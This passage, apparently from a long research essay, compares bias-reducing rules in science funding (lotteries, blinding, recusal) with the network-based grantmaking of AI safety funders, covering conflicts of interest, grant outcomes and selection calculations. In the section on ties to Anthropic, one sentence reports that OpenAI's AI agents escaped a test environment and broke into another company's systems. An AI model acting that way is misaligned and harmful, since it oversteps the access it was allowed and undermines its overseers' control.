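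Results from the UK's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) are less encouraging. NERC funds its top-rated applications directly and draws lots in the next band. Before the lottery, the award rate was about 16 percentage points higher for white applicants than for others, and afterwards the gap was about 9 points. But NERC's *Analysis of the influence of the partial randomisation intervention* (2025) calculates that a typical draw would have left a gap of about 12 points, so part of the improvement was luck. The whole change was also small enough to be due to chance.

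Even a lottery among all the applications that NERC considered good enough to fund would have done little to close the gaps. A lottery can't correct bias in the earlier decisions about which applications enter it. A German funder instead held the lottery before peer review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) studied this funder's programme for new ideas in university teaching. In 2024, about 5,800 eligible applicants each sent a description of at most 1,500 characters. The funder chose 500 of them by lot to write full proposals, and reviewers selected 152 of those proposals.

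Women's share of applications rose from 41% in 2022 to 45% in both lottery years, and their share of awards from 38% to about 47%. But the 2022 round was first come, first served, which may have favoured people with more free time, so this is weak evidence that a lottery beats ordinary peer review. The savings are clearer. Luebber and colleagues estimate that the process cost €4.2 million in working time, compared with €13.1 million if everyone likely to apply had written a full proposal. The drawback is that the funder rejected more than nine in ten ideas before anyone had judged them, which could be a serious loss if a few ideas are far better than the rest.

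The main objection to holding a lottery after review is that experts may know which of the good proposals are best. The Volkswagen Foundation tested this between 2013 and 2021 by having a jury choose some of the eligible proposals and selecting others by lottery. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* reports that the two groups did not differ in publications or patent applications. But the programme was for unconventional ideas, and these counts could easily miss a single project that changed its field.

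A lottery can also pass over an excellent proposal and fund one that only just met the threshold. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) criticises simple threshold lotteries for this reason. Funders can avoid this by drawing lots only among proposals that reviewers can't tell apart. The Swiss National Science Foundation did so near the funding line in a fellowship scheme for junior researchers. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021) sets out a statistical method for identifying these proposals, but it doesn't show whether the lottery changed who applied or won.

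A sharp threshold also gives reviewers a new way to favour friends. Suppose every application that scores at least 70 has a 40% chance of winning and the rest have none. A reviewer who raises a friend's score from 69 to 70 then raises the friend's chance from zero to 40%. If the chance instead rose steadily from zero at 60 to 80% at 80, the same favour would add only 4 percentage points. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) proposes a gradual lottery like this, in which small changes in scores have only small effects on anyone's chances.

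Lotteries also let funders see what happens to good applicants who don't get the money. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, by Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, followed 88 shortlisted researchers in New Zealand's lottery for an average of 3.8 years and compared winners with losers, who differed only by chance. A funder that also let some applications from just below its threshold into the draw could measure how marginal projects turn out, and whether those from its friends do worse than the rest.

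| Rule | Bias addressed | Information lost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding identities | Halo effects and personal loyalty | The applicant's record, unless reviewers see it later | Moderate: a large experiment, but no data on later results |
| Not scoring investigator and institution | Deference to reputation | The difference between adequate and outstanding teams | Weak: a before-and-after comparison of how scores are weighted |
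| Reporting categories instead of scores | Small favours in the panel's vote | The panel's ranking within each category | None yet: the NIH has only proposed it |
| Recusal | Votes for close colleagues | What the tied reviewer knows | Weak to moderate: colleagues' scores stay higher after the member leaves |
| Limits on service | Favours among regular reviewers | A little experience | Weak: a correlation with tampering |
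| Mixed panels | One group getting most of the favours | Some expertise, if background outweighs it | Weak: mostly correlations |
| Independent scores before discussion | Social pressure at meetings | Almost none, if discussion follows | Moderate for social pressure, but reviewers' own preferences remain |
| Lottery after review | Favouritism among good applications, and people not applying | Fine distinctions between good proposals | Moderate for who applies, weak for who wins and for later results |
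| Lottery before review | Bias in deciding who may submit a full proposal | Any judgement of the ideas not drawn | Weak: the comparison was with first come, first served |

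## How AI safety funders use personal networks

The main funders of AI safety work use few of the rules that science agencies have tried. They choose grantmakers whose judgement they trust and give them a lot of freedom, including to fund people they know. Many of the funders and grantees come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

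### How the funders find and approve grants

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has directed about $7 billion since 2014 to causes ranging from global health to AI safety. Almost all of it came from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* says that staff find most grantees themselves and only occasionally run open calls. As in venture capital, much of the selection therefore happens before anyone compares applicants. An investigator talks to a possible grantee, writes up the idea for a senior colleague, and then usually spends one to three months looking into it. The investigator's manager and senior leaders decide. An outside partner such as the Good Ventures Foundation gives formal approval, but more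 than 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient's leaders approve get paid. Some senior staff also have a small pool of money for grants that skip the standard approval.

Many staff at Coefficient Giving have close ties to organisations that benefit from its grants, according to its *Conflict of Interest Policy*. Each investigator keeps a list of relatives, partners, close friends, past employers, mentors and other relationships that could cause a conflict. The legal team then recommends a remedy, which can be telling the approvers about the conflict, bringing in an independent reviewer or taking the investigator off the grant. The choice depends partly on whether another suitable reviewer is available, so conflicts in a small field may get weaker remedies.

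The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on which grants to make, and expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million from its 2026 rounds. Organisations can apply without an introduction, but "speculators" first decide whether to give them a quick grant, which guarantees a place in the main round. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the speculators, who can stay anonymous. SFF reports that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a quick grant. This figure covers only applications that were evaluated, so we can't use it to work out how many the speculators turned away.

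SFF and its funder then invite a group of "recommenders", who must at least skim every eligible application and may ask organisations they know to apply. Each recommender estimates how much good additional money would do at each organisation, and Tallinn decides how much weight to give each recommender. The system favours projects that one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone quite likes. One strong supporter can therefore be enough to get a project funded, which helps applicants with unusual ideas but also applicants with a friend in the group.

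In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grant round, twelve recommenders, three of them anonymous, helped allocate $34.3 million. One was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit that was also an applicant. MIRI was recommended for $1.6 million, most of it conditional on matching donations. Nearly all of that came from recommenders in a separate track from Soares's. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) breaks down each award by track but does not list recommenders' conflicts of interest, so outsiders can't check for ties between applicants and recommenders, especially the anonymous ones.

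The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made smaller grants, many of them to individuals. Its part-time managers spent most of their working time on the kind of work they wanted to fund. *April 2019* (EA Funds, 2019) describes an early round in which they took open applications, voted independently and then discussed the results before choosing 21 grantees.

The fund announced in 2026 that it was closing because its managers wanted to do other things. A new team will run a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which accepts applications at any time and requires no introduction. The new fund will have to build its own reputation because, as *Closing the LTFF* puts it, the old fund's record is "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement". About a quarter of the remaining money will go to the successor, and the old managers will distribute the rest, mainly through a new platform, Lightcone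 Commons.

Oliver Habryka, one of those managers, launched the platform and describes it in *Lightcone Commons*. Funders choose which evaluators to rely on, and evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct. Tallinn and Moskovitz were among the expected funders of the first round. Two of its seven named evaluators, Soares and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, had been SFF recommenders in 2025. SFF recommended $1.3 million for Habryka's own organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, that year. Because of this overlap, an applicant's reputation with one funder, good or bad, can easily affect their chances with the next.

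Manifund relies on individual judgement more than the other funders do. It gives experts, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 or more, which they can grant on their own. Manifund (2025) encourages "local" grants, made within a regrantor's own network to people whom larger funders haven't noticed. For example, it would rather the regrantor Evan Hubinger fund his own mentees than fund the programme through which he mentors them. Several of the 2025 regrantors had earlier been Manifund grantees. Anyone can post a proposal on the site, including people no regrantor knows.

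Manifund publishes the most about its decisions. Its *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants worth $5.1 million, often with the regrantor's reasons. In the 2025 cycle, eight projects received about 55% of the $2 million that regrantors gave. Forethought, a research group, received the most, with $365,000 from five regrantors. Neel Nanda, who gave $200,000 of that, wrote that he had asked Forethought to apply. Joel Becker gave $150,000 to another group and described his view of it as "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues".

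| Funder | Who checks a grant before approval | What outsiders can see about ties |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | A manager and senior leaders, plus an independent reviewer in some conflicts | Many grants, but not staff members' relationships with grantees |
| SFF | Other recommenders and Tallinn | The names of recommenders who agree to publication |
| LTFF | Other fund managers | Some conflicts, if managers chose to publish them |
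| Manifund | No other regrantor has to agree | The regrantor's name and usually their reasons, sometimes with a note on conflicts |

### The hits-based case for funding friends

The best-known defence of this approach is *Hits-based Giving* (2016), an essay for Open Philanthropy by Holden Karnofsky, who led the organisation at the time. Karnofsky suspected that a few enormous successes account for most of the good philanthropy does. If so, a funder should judge a grant by its expected result rather than its chance of success. By this standard, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths is no better than one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He was willing to support projects that had a greater than 90% chance of failure.

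His examples of past hits include the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the farming research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of early research on the contraceptive pill. He expected ideas like these to look wrong to most people at first, so a funder who waits for strong evidence or expert agreement will miss them. He also thought philanthropists were well placed to take such risks because they don't have to make a profit or justify each decision to a wide audience.

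People who see promise in a neglected idea often know one another, and Open Philanthropy deliberately hired specialists with strong connections in their fields. Karnofsky shared a house with friends interested in effective altruism. If he had barred his friends from advising him or seeking money, he would have lost some of the people whose opinions he valued most. And if a handful of projects produce most of the benefit, missing one of them could do more harm than making many wasted grants. He therefore refused to put "extremely high weight" on avoiding conflicts of interest and echo chambers.

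He offered safeguards. Staff would tell decision-makers about relevant connections, look for the best counter-arguments, and try to understand the most important issues themselves instead of relying on friends. They would also ask how their relationships might be distorting their views, and consult colleagues without those ties. He still expected to recommend some grants that many of his friends supported and few other people cared about.

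This is a good argument against a complete ban on funding friends, but a weaker one for trusting friends' recommendations, because it assumes that a funder can tell a friend's brilliant ideas from their ordinary ones. Karnofsky accepted that the risk of losing objectivity was much higher in these cases, but his safeguards depend almost entirely on the funder's own staff.

Hits-based giving also makes mistakes harder to notice. A funder whose grants each have a one-in-ten chance of success will see 20 failures in a row about 12% of the time. If she has overrated her friends and the real chance is one in twenty, she will see such a run about 36% of the time. A run of 20 failures is therefore only weak evidence that she is choosing badly.

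### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Dario Amodei's sister, Daniela.

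Open Philanthropy made the grant to OpenAI mainly to gain influence, and it received no equity. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member were to oversee the organization's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy considered the existing informal relationships between the two staffs an advantage because they would make communication easier.

Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers in judging that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two organisations that best fitted its aims. It did not say which advisers, but two of them worked at OpenAI. Staff also talked to other AI labs and safety organisations before deciding.

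The disclosure let readers take the relationships into account, but it doesn't show that the grant was a favour. A funder worried about AI had an obvious reason to want a seat on the board of a leading lab, regardless of who its director lived with. By August of the same year, Open Philanthropy had stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it supported, so readers would probably not learn about similar ties today.

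The grant's effect is hard to determine. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had discussed the grant with Karnofsky thought that without the money OpenAI would most likely have held its next fundraising round sooner. That estimate leaves out the board seat, which was the main reason for the grant.

### Critics and the funders' replies

Critics say that friends, housemates and former colleagues in AI safety fund one another. Some have claimed that researchers almost need close ties to Open Philanthropy's staff to get funding for technical work. Others reply that people who care about AI safety tend to move to Berkeley, where researchers and grantmakers work in the same offices and go to the same parties. If so, even a perfectly fair funder would have ties to many of the people it funds.

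In 2020, the LTFF posted a draft conflict-of-interest policy for public comment in *Request for Feedback*. Under the draft, a manager would withdraw from a decision about a relative or a current romantic partner. A manager who lived with an applicant or was a close friend could still vote, as long as the fund made the connection public. Ordinary friendships required neither disclosure nor withdrawal. The fund expected to make many of its grants to people its managers already knew.

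Several commenters thought this was too lax. They wanted managers to withdraw from decisions about close friends and current collaborators, but suggested a manager could still share information while the others voted. One said Open Philanthropy's decision to stop disclosing relationships had made its work less trustworthy, since any grant might have been biased. This commenter thought disclosure mattered even more at the LTFF, because its donors relied on public information, much as shareholders in a listed company do.

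Habryka replied that usually only one or two managers knew enough about a project to judge it, and they were also the ones most likely to know the applicant. All the managers were part-time, and the full group could spend no more than about an hour on each grant. If the informed manager withdrew, the others would either reject a good project or rely on that manager's opinion anyway, in which case the vote would only look independent. He also worried that strict rules would punish applicants for building relationships with funders. When the only strong supporter of a grant had a mild conflict of interest, the fund looked for more outside references but usually still considered that person's vote.

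This reply is convincing about the harm of losing a well-informed manager, but much of the problem comes from how little time the fund had. A funder with more staff could pay someone else to learn enough to judge the project. The LTFF's later interim policy made withdrawal the default, as the critics wanted, though managers who withdrew could still offer information. It allowed exceptions when nobody else could judge the application well, for example if an applicant lived with the only manager who understood the research. But it also made public disclosure optional, which the critics did not want.

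SFF, the LTFF and Manifund have all accepted open applications, which help people who have no introduction, but the funders still choose many of the judges through their networks. EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, once appointed a group of fund managers privately. A commenter on *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* accepted that decision but asked for public applications in future, because suitable people might not know anyone who could nominate them. Manifund, however, accepts applications from people who want to become regrantors.

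### Ties to Anthropic

In 2026, much of the concern is about Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. Daniela Amodei is its president, and Karnofsky has said in an interview that he and Amodei are married and own equity in the company. He no longer runs Coefficient, which Alexander Berger has led since 2023, so this relationship is more relevant to the organisation's past decisions than to its present ones.

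A larger issue is that the field's future money may come from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees. TNW reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, that they have about $370 billion in philanthropic assets between them. Giving away 10% of that a year would come to $37 billion, more than 18 times what Coefficient expects to give in 2026. The estimate depends on the companies' valuations, and Berger expects the money to arrive only if both companies go public.

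If Anthropic's employees become major donors, organisations that check AI companies could depend on fortunes those companies created. Redwood Research, for example, has received $36.6 million from Coefficient. It was one of two groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate after its AI agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Berger said of Coefficient, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". The source of Coefficient's money so far supports him, but it doesn't show how donations from Anthropic's employees would change the field.

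Many of Manifund's best regrantors have been AI lab employees, according to its *Regranting in 2026* (2026), and it now wants such employees to pay for part of their own grant budgets. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* mentions that Becker, one of its most active regrantors, now works at Anthropic. A lab employee may be an excellent judge of safety research, but if she uses her shares in the lab to fund people she knows, she has both a personal tie to the grantee and a financial interest in a company the grantee may criticise.

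### How the grants turned out

There is little independent evidence on results. The most useful is Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), which examines the outcomes of 23 LTFF grants, worth $803,650 in total, at least two years after the fund made them.

| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
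| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Of the 23 grants, 11 (48%) did at least as well as expected. If all six unclear grants did too, the share would be 74%. Sempere described the result as a 30 to 40% success rate, which felt disappointing but might be about right for a fund that takes big risks.

These are one person's judgements, based mostly on short internet searches. Sempere found little online about many grantees, but following up on some of the grants suggested that some had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Even the clear successes are difficult to value. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, received a $39,000 grant, and his average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere counted this as better than expected but couldn't tell whether the videos had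 led anyone to become a researcher or donor.

Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000 or almost a fifth of the money in the two rounds, because of perceived conflicts of interest. These exclusions show how hard it is to find an evaluator who knows the field but not the grantees. Sempere later became a Manifund regrantor.

Grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed did much better than the others. A funder can often learn about this experience from a CV and past work, without knowing the applicant personally. But Sempere did not record which grantees had ties to the fund's managers, so we can't tell from the results whether those ties helped the managers choose grantees.

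Manifund's own evidence consists of successes it selected afterwards. Its main example is Timaeus, a research group that received $143,000 from four regrantors in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which won a $160 million grant from Coefficient. Manifund calculates that the $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million if it had been an investment, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on all its regranting.

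This calculation treats a later grant like a successful exit. But an IPO depends mostly on outsiders, while AI safety funders watch one another closely. According to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*, two of the four regrantors added money to Timaeus because Hubinger had funded and endorsed it. Manifund also thinks early public comments from regrantors probably helped Timaeus raise money from SFF. The later funding could therefore partly reflect the first funder's opinion rather than an independent judgement of the work.

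Use by people outside the funding network is better evidence. In 2023, Manifund gave Neuronpedia its first funding, a $2,500 grant. Researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic now use the tools Neuronpedia went on to build for studying the inside of AI models. This small, quick grant succeeded, but the project had started as a proposal on Manifund's open site, so it supports open applications as much as personal networks.

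No public dataset records the ties between AI safety grantmakers and the applicants they rejected. Without one, researchers can't tell whether grantmakers' friends win grants more often than equally good strangers. Coefficient's investigators keep lists of their relationships, which would provide part of the data, but the lists are internal. Its staff also find most grantees themselves, so even a complete record of rejections would leave out the people they never thought to contact.

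## What the evidence predicts for AI safety grants and their returns

AI safety funders probably learn more from knowing their applicants than science agencies do, but they are less likely to notice when that knowledge misleads them. Whether choosing grantees through a network raises returns depends on how much better grantmakers judge people they know, and on how many good projects they miss by not looking outside it. Nobody has measured either for AI safety, so these predictions rest on findings from other fields and some simple calculations.

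### Which findings carry over

Many AI safety grants go to people with almost no public record. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that later became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. A stranger reading the proposal would have had little evidence to judge it by. The first cohort had five fellows. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) cites a report that MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, and that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. In venture capital, Garfinkel and colleagues found that university ties mattered most when the founder's university was less prestigious, so a funder should also learn more from ties in AI safety than at the NIH, where most applicants have long publication lists.

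The kind of tie matters, though. A grantmaker who has mentored an applicant or followed their research resembles the NIH reviewers Li studied, who were both better informed and more biased about work in their own area. A grantmaker who knows the applicant from parties has less information about their work, and the evidence on home-town ties in China is a reason to be wary of such social ties.

AI safety grantmakers often help grantees after making a grant, which makes them more like venture investors than NIH reviewers in this respect. Hazell worked at Coefficient Giving for two and a half years and spent about a third of that time on work other than making grants, such as advising grantees and introducing people. Ties between grantmakers and grantees could therefore improve the projects themselves as well as the choice of which projects to fund.

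Hazell roughly estimates that 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants, and that they would direct over $1 billion in 2026. Many of them know one another, so they may share blind spots. Gompers and colleagues found that similar investors do worse when they invest together, but most of the harm seems to come from decisions they make after investing. Grantmakers rarely run the organisations they fund, so this finding probably applies to them only in part.

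Some AI safety funders also let one enthusiast get a project funded. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested a similar rule for choosing a few more papers to accept from 10,625 that a leading AI conference had rejected. Papers with the best average scores later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than papers that one reviewer liked far more than the others did. Choosing papers by one reviewer's enthusiasm worked about as well as a lottery.

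This is a reason to doubt lone champions, but conference reviewers mostly know only the paper, while a grantmaker who has worked with the applicant may have better reasons for enthusiasm. Wang also cites a study of ARPA-E, an American energy research agency whose programme directors choose projects themselves. The directors favoured proposals that divided reviewers, and this did not significantly worsen the projects' short-term performance.

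AI safety grantmakers also have no equivalent of an IPO to reveal their mistakes. Hazell writes that many of the most impressive successes are too sensitive to describe, so outsiders can't check them. *Austin's Scores* reviews a small funding round in which three projects produced almost all of the value. Austin had at first dismissed two of the three, and doubted that the investors as a group had picked winners very well. Without that review, they might have kept trusting their first impressions.

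### Judging well and searching widely

A funder with limited time can study a few familiar applicants closely or many strangers briefly. Animal and plant breeders face a similar choice, and a formula in Walsh (2023), in *Short-Term Selection Response*, can be adapted to grants:

average quality of funded projects = average of the pool + accuracy × selection intensity × standard deviation.

Accuracy is the correlation between the funder's scores and the projects' true quality, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement. Selection intensity is how far above average the chosen projects would be, in standard deviations, if the funder ranked them perfectly. If quality follows a normal distribution, selection intensity depends only on the share of projects funded. The table in Groen Kennisnet's *Appendix*, written for breeders, gives an intensity of 1.40 for the top 20% and 2.42 for the top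 2%.

Suppose one funder picks 10 of 50 applicants from its network with an accuracy of 0.6, and another picks 10 of 500 applicants from an open call with an accuracy of 0.3. The first funder's projects will be 0.6 × 1.40 = 0.84 standard deviations above average, and the second's will be 0.3 × 2.42 = 0.73. Picking from the network gives better projects here even though the open call has ten times as many applicants, but the open call would give better ones if its accuracy were above about 0.35.

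These numbers are only an illustration, and small changes can reverse the result.

| Change to the example | Known applicants | Open call at 0.3 accuracy | Accuracy the open call needs to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| The open call attracts only 200 applicants | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| The open call attracts 1,000 applicants | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Accuracy with known applicants is only 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
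| Known applicants are 0.5 standard deviations better on average | 1.34 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Each funder makes 25 grants instead of 10 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.23 |

The last row matters because AI safety funders have more and more money. A funder that backs half the people it knows can't be very selective, however well it knows them. Manifund similarly argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. Its solution is to add grantmakers with different contacts, which widens the search without an open call.

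An accuracy of 0.6 is quite generous. *Assessing quality of selection procedures* (Bartoš and Martinková, 2022) gives the reliability of a single NIH reviewer's score as 0.34, where 1 would mean that reviewers always agreed. In their model, accuracy can't exceed the square root of reliability, which is about 0.58 for one reviewer and 0.77 for the average score of nearly three. So the example assumes that the funder judges people it knows slightly better than a single NIH reviewer could, even one looking for exactly the right things.

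Real accuracy is probably lower, but it's hard to say by how much. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) reports that studies find little or no relationship between review scores and later citations. Most of these studies cover only funded projects. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) points out that funded applications all have similar, high scores, so such studies are a weak test of whether reviewers can tell good applications from bad ones.

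Reviewing strangers also costs money. If each review costs $200 and each grant is $50,000, a funder with $500,000 can review 50 applicants and make almost 10 grants, or review 500 and make 8. Suppose the average project does 1 unit of good, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The open call would then need an accuracy of about 0.50, instead of 0.35, to do as much good in total. With much larger grants, the cost of review would hardly matter.

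A funder could also skim all 500 applications with an accuracy of 0.3, then study the best 50 closely. If close study gave an accuracy of 0.45, still well below the 0.6 for people the funder knows, its 10 grants would be about 1.1 standard deviations above average. This approach would beat both original methods but take more staff time than either.

A funder could also consider all applicants together and use what it knows about the 50 familiar ones. With accuracies of 0.6 for them and 0.3 for the 450 strangers, it would fund about six people it knows and four strangers, for an average of 0.92. Familiar applicants would be about 13 times as likely to win a grant, and their projects would do better on average, even though the funder used the same bar for everyone. An AI safety fund could therefore appear to favour people it knows without doing so.

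Most AI safety funding is hard for strangers to apply for. Manifund expects the 13 funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Only about 8% of that comes from funders that accept general applications, though Coefficient Giving also runs open calls for particular kinds of work. Open calls attract many applications. A $1 million round on grantmaking.ai funded 33 of 581 projects, and Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 42 grants from 654 applications. At those acceptance rates, the open call in the example would need an accuracy of a little over 0.4 to match the network.

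### The chance of finding the best project

Averages matter less to a funder that expects a few projects to do most of the good. *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) studied 227 biomedical grants and found that 30% of them produced 89% of the citation impact. If AI safety is similar, a funder should care a lot about whether its pool includes the best project.

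If knowing the funder is unrelated to project quality, a network pool of 50 has a 10% chance of containing the best of 500 projects. A funder with an accuracy of 0.6 would usually recognise that project if it were in the pool, so it would fund it about 9% of the time. The open call always includes the best project and would fund it about 12% of the time. So the network has the better average in the original example, but the open call is slightly more likely to fund the best project.

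But networks are rarely random samples. If people in the network have projects that are half a standard deviation better on average, the chance that the best project is among them rises from 10% to just over 30%. The network funder would then fund the best project about a quarter of the time, twice as often as the open call would. If the difference is a full standard deviation, the best project is in the network about 65% of the time.

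A grantmaker's network may contain more than its share of the best projects. MATS admits only 4–7% of applicants, so a grantmaker who mostly knows its alumni knows an unusually able group. But an excellent idea that contradicts what the network believes may be less likely than average to come from inside it. If so, a network with 10% of all projects would contain the best one less than 10% of the time, and hits-based giving would be a reason to look outside it.

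Gallo and colleagues also found that the programme's total citation impact was higher in years with more applications. Between 2001 and 2006, applications rose from 182 to 550 and total impact rose more than fivefold, on a roughly constant budget. This fits the idea that larger applicant pools contain more high-impact projects. But the evidence covers only a few years, and the programme also made more awards, so the larger pool may not have caused the increase.

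### When the same network judges the results

A network can look better than it is if the people who choose grants also decide which ones succeeded. Manifund's list of its best grants includes $7,200 for five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness in 2023. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million from funders including Macroscopic and Longview. Both funders find most of their grantees themselves, so, as with Timaeus, their support may not be independent.

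Suppose one in five funded projects is good. If a second funder judges independently, and backs 60% of the good projects and 20% of the others, its support raises the chance that a project is good from 20% to 43%. If the second funder backs whatever the first one recommends, its support adds no evidence. Real funders are somewhere between these two cases, but outsiders can't tell where.

Jobs can be a circular measure too, because the same funders may pay for both a training programme and its alumni's jobs at AI safety organisations. A job at a government institute is better evidence, because the employer doesn't depend on those funders. Eleos also carried out the first officially commissioned welfare evaluations of a frontier AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. This shows that someone outside philanthropy found its work useful, though Anthropic has many ties to AI safety funders.

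Rejections can be circular in the same way. If every funder in a small network turns down a project, it will probably end, and the funders may take its end as evidence that they were right to reject it.

A funder could reduce the problem by deciding what would count as success before making a grant, and by asking people who don't depend on the funder's money to judge the results, though they may understand the work less well. For research, one compromise is to have insiders explain what a project achieved and outsiders decide whether anyone has used it.

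### What each explanation predicts

If favouritism explains why AI safety grantmakers fund people they know, close friends should be more likely to get grants even when the grantmaker knows little about their work. This advantage should be largest where one person can approve a grant alone.

If grantmakers favour people they know because they have better information about them, former mentees and collaborators should benefit more than friends from other parts of life. Connections should matter most for first grants and less once an organisation has a public record. They should also hurt weak applicants.

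If earlier disadvantage is the main cause, the gap should come from who could afford to move to Berkeley, who found a mentor and who got a first grant. Changing how funders judge applications would then do little to narrow the gap, but paying for training and early projects outside Berkeley could narrow it a lot.

| Observation | Favouritism | Better information | Earlier disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
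| Results of marginal grants | Worse inside the network than outside | Equal | Equal |
| A grantmaker leaves | Fewer grants to that person's contacts, and better results | Fewer grants to those contacts, and worse results | Little change |
| Outsiders re-score applications without names | Their scores predict results better than the original ones | Their scores predict results worse | Their scores mostly agree with the original ones |

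### Tests that funders could run

Funders could start by studying the grants they only just accepted or rejected, since average results can hide a lower standard for friends. The Long-Term Future Fund has published lists of such grants, but it fictionalised them to protect applicants. Its managers could give the real list to a researcher, who would record each applicant's ties to the fund and follow up on the projects.

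A sudden increase in money also shows how marginal projects perform. When stimulus money allowed the NIH's heart institute to fund 165 projects that had missed its cut-off, those projects had about as much citation impact per dollar as 458 projects above the cut-off, according to Wang. SFF had a similar windfall in 2026, when it recommended $63.1 million in its main round, more than twice the top of its original estimate of $14 million to $28 million. SFF could work out which grants it would have made with $28 million, then compare how the additional grants to insiders and outsiders turn out.

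Most funders make too few grants for this test. If 10% of marginal grants succeeded in one group and 20% in the other, researchers would need about 200 grants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. SFF's main round had only 115 grants. BlueDot Impact, which gives small grants to people starting out in AI safety and biosecurity, had made 1,276 by November 2026, so it could run the test much sooner. Funders that make fewer grants would have to pool their records.

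Staff changes offer another way to test whether ties affect grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's successor has a new head but, according to EA Funds, a largely overlapping scope. If the old managers' contacts get a smaller share of its grants than they got from the old fund, ties probably mattered. But several of the old managers still make grants elsewhere, and their contacts may apply there instead. When a grantmaker changes employers, as Hazell did in moving from Coefficient Giving to the Astralis Foundation, researchers could also check whether funding for the grantmaker's contacts moves too.

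Researchers could test whether ties between evaluators and applicants affect scores without waiting for the grants' results. Lightcone Commons has 15 evaluators, many of whom may assess the same applications. A researcher could check whether evaluators with a tie to an applicant give higher scores than those without one, as Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub did for nationality. Only the grants' later results could show whether the higher scores were right.

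For blind re-scoring, a funder could remove the names from a few hundred old applications and ask researchers from neighbouring fields to score them. The reviewers would need to understand the work without recognising the applicants. A reader commenting on *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* suggested the simpler step of collecting reviewers' first opinions privately before they see the discussion. The organisers had considered hiding the scores but decided against it for that round.

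All of these tests would be more useful if funders also followed the projects they rejected. Conference papers are easy to trace, yet Wang could verify later citations for only 70% of the rejected ones. Unpublished AI safety projects would be harder to trace, so funders should ask applicants for permission to contact them later.

### How strong the case for networks is

The argument for choosing grantees through networks is that grantmakers have little time and little public information. Hazell saw promising proposals at Coefficient Giving wait too long or get rejected because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. A grantmaker who already knows the applicant can decide faster and may know things that no application would reveal. Networks can also admit new people. For example, someone with no contacts can apply to MATS, become a fellow, and be known to grantmakers a year later.

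The counterargument is that funders don't know what they are missing. Open Philanthropy's *Reflecting on our recent effective giving* reports that staff were surprised to learn of several new initiatives through the funder's first open call for groups that encourage effective donations. About half of the applications reached a second stage, and 11 won funding. The call was outside AI safety, but the funder already had specialists looking for grantees. *We're building grantmaking.ai* argues that most AI safety opportunities are also hidden behind insider networks. As budgets grow, funders will also run out of excellent projects among people they already know.

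The case against relying only on networks seems stronger than the case against using them at all. The confidence levels below are judgements based on all of this evidence, not results of the calculations.

| Prediction | Confidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who know a grantmaker win more often than strangers with similar records | 95% | Some grantmakers may be stricter with friends to avoid criticism |
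| Some of the gap would remain if funders treated equal records equally | 90% | The field is young, so insiders have had less time to build an advantage |
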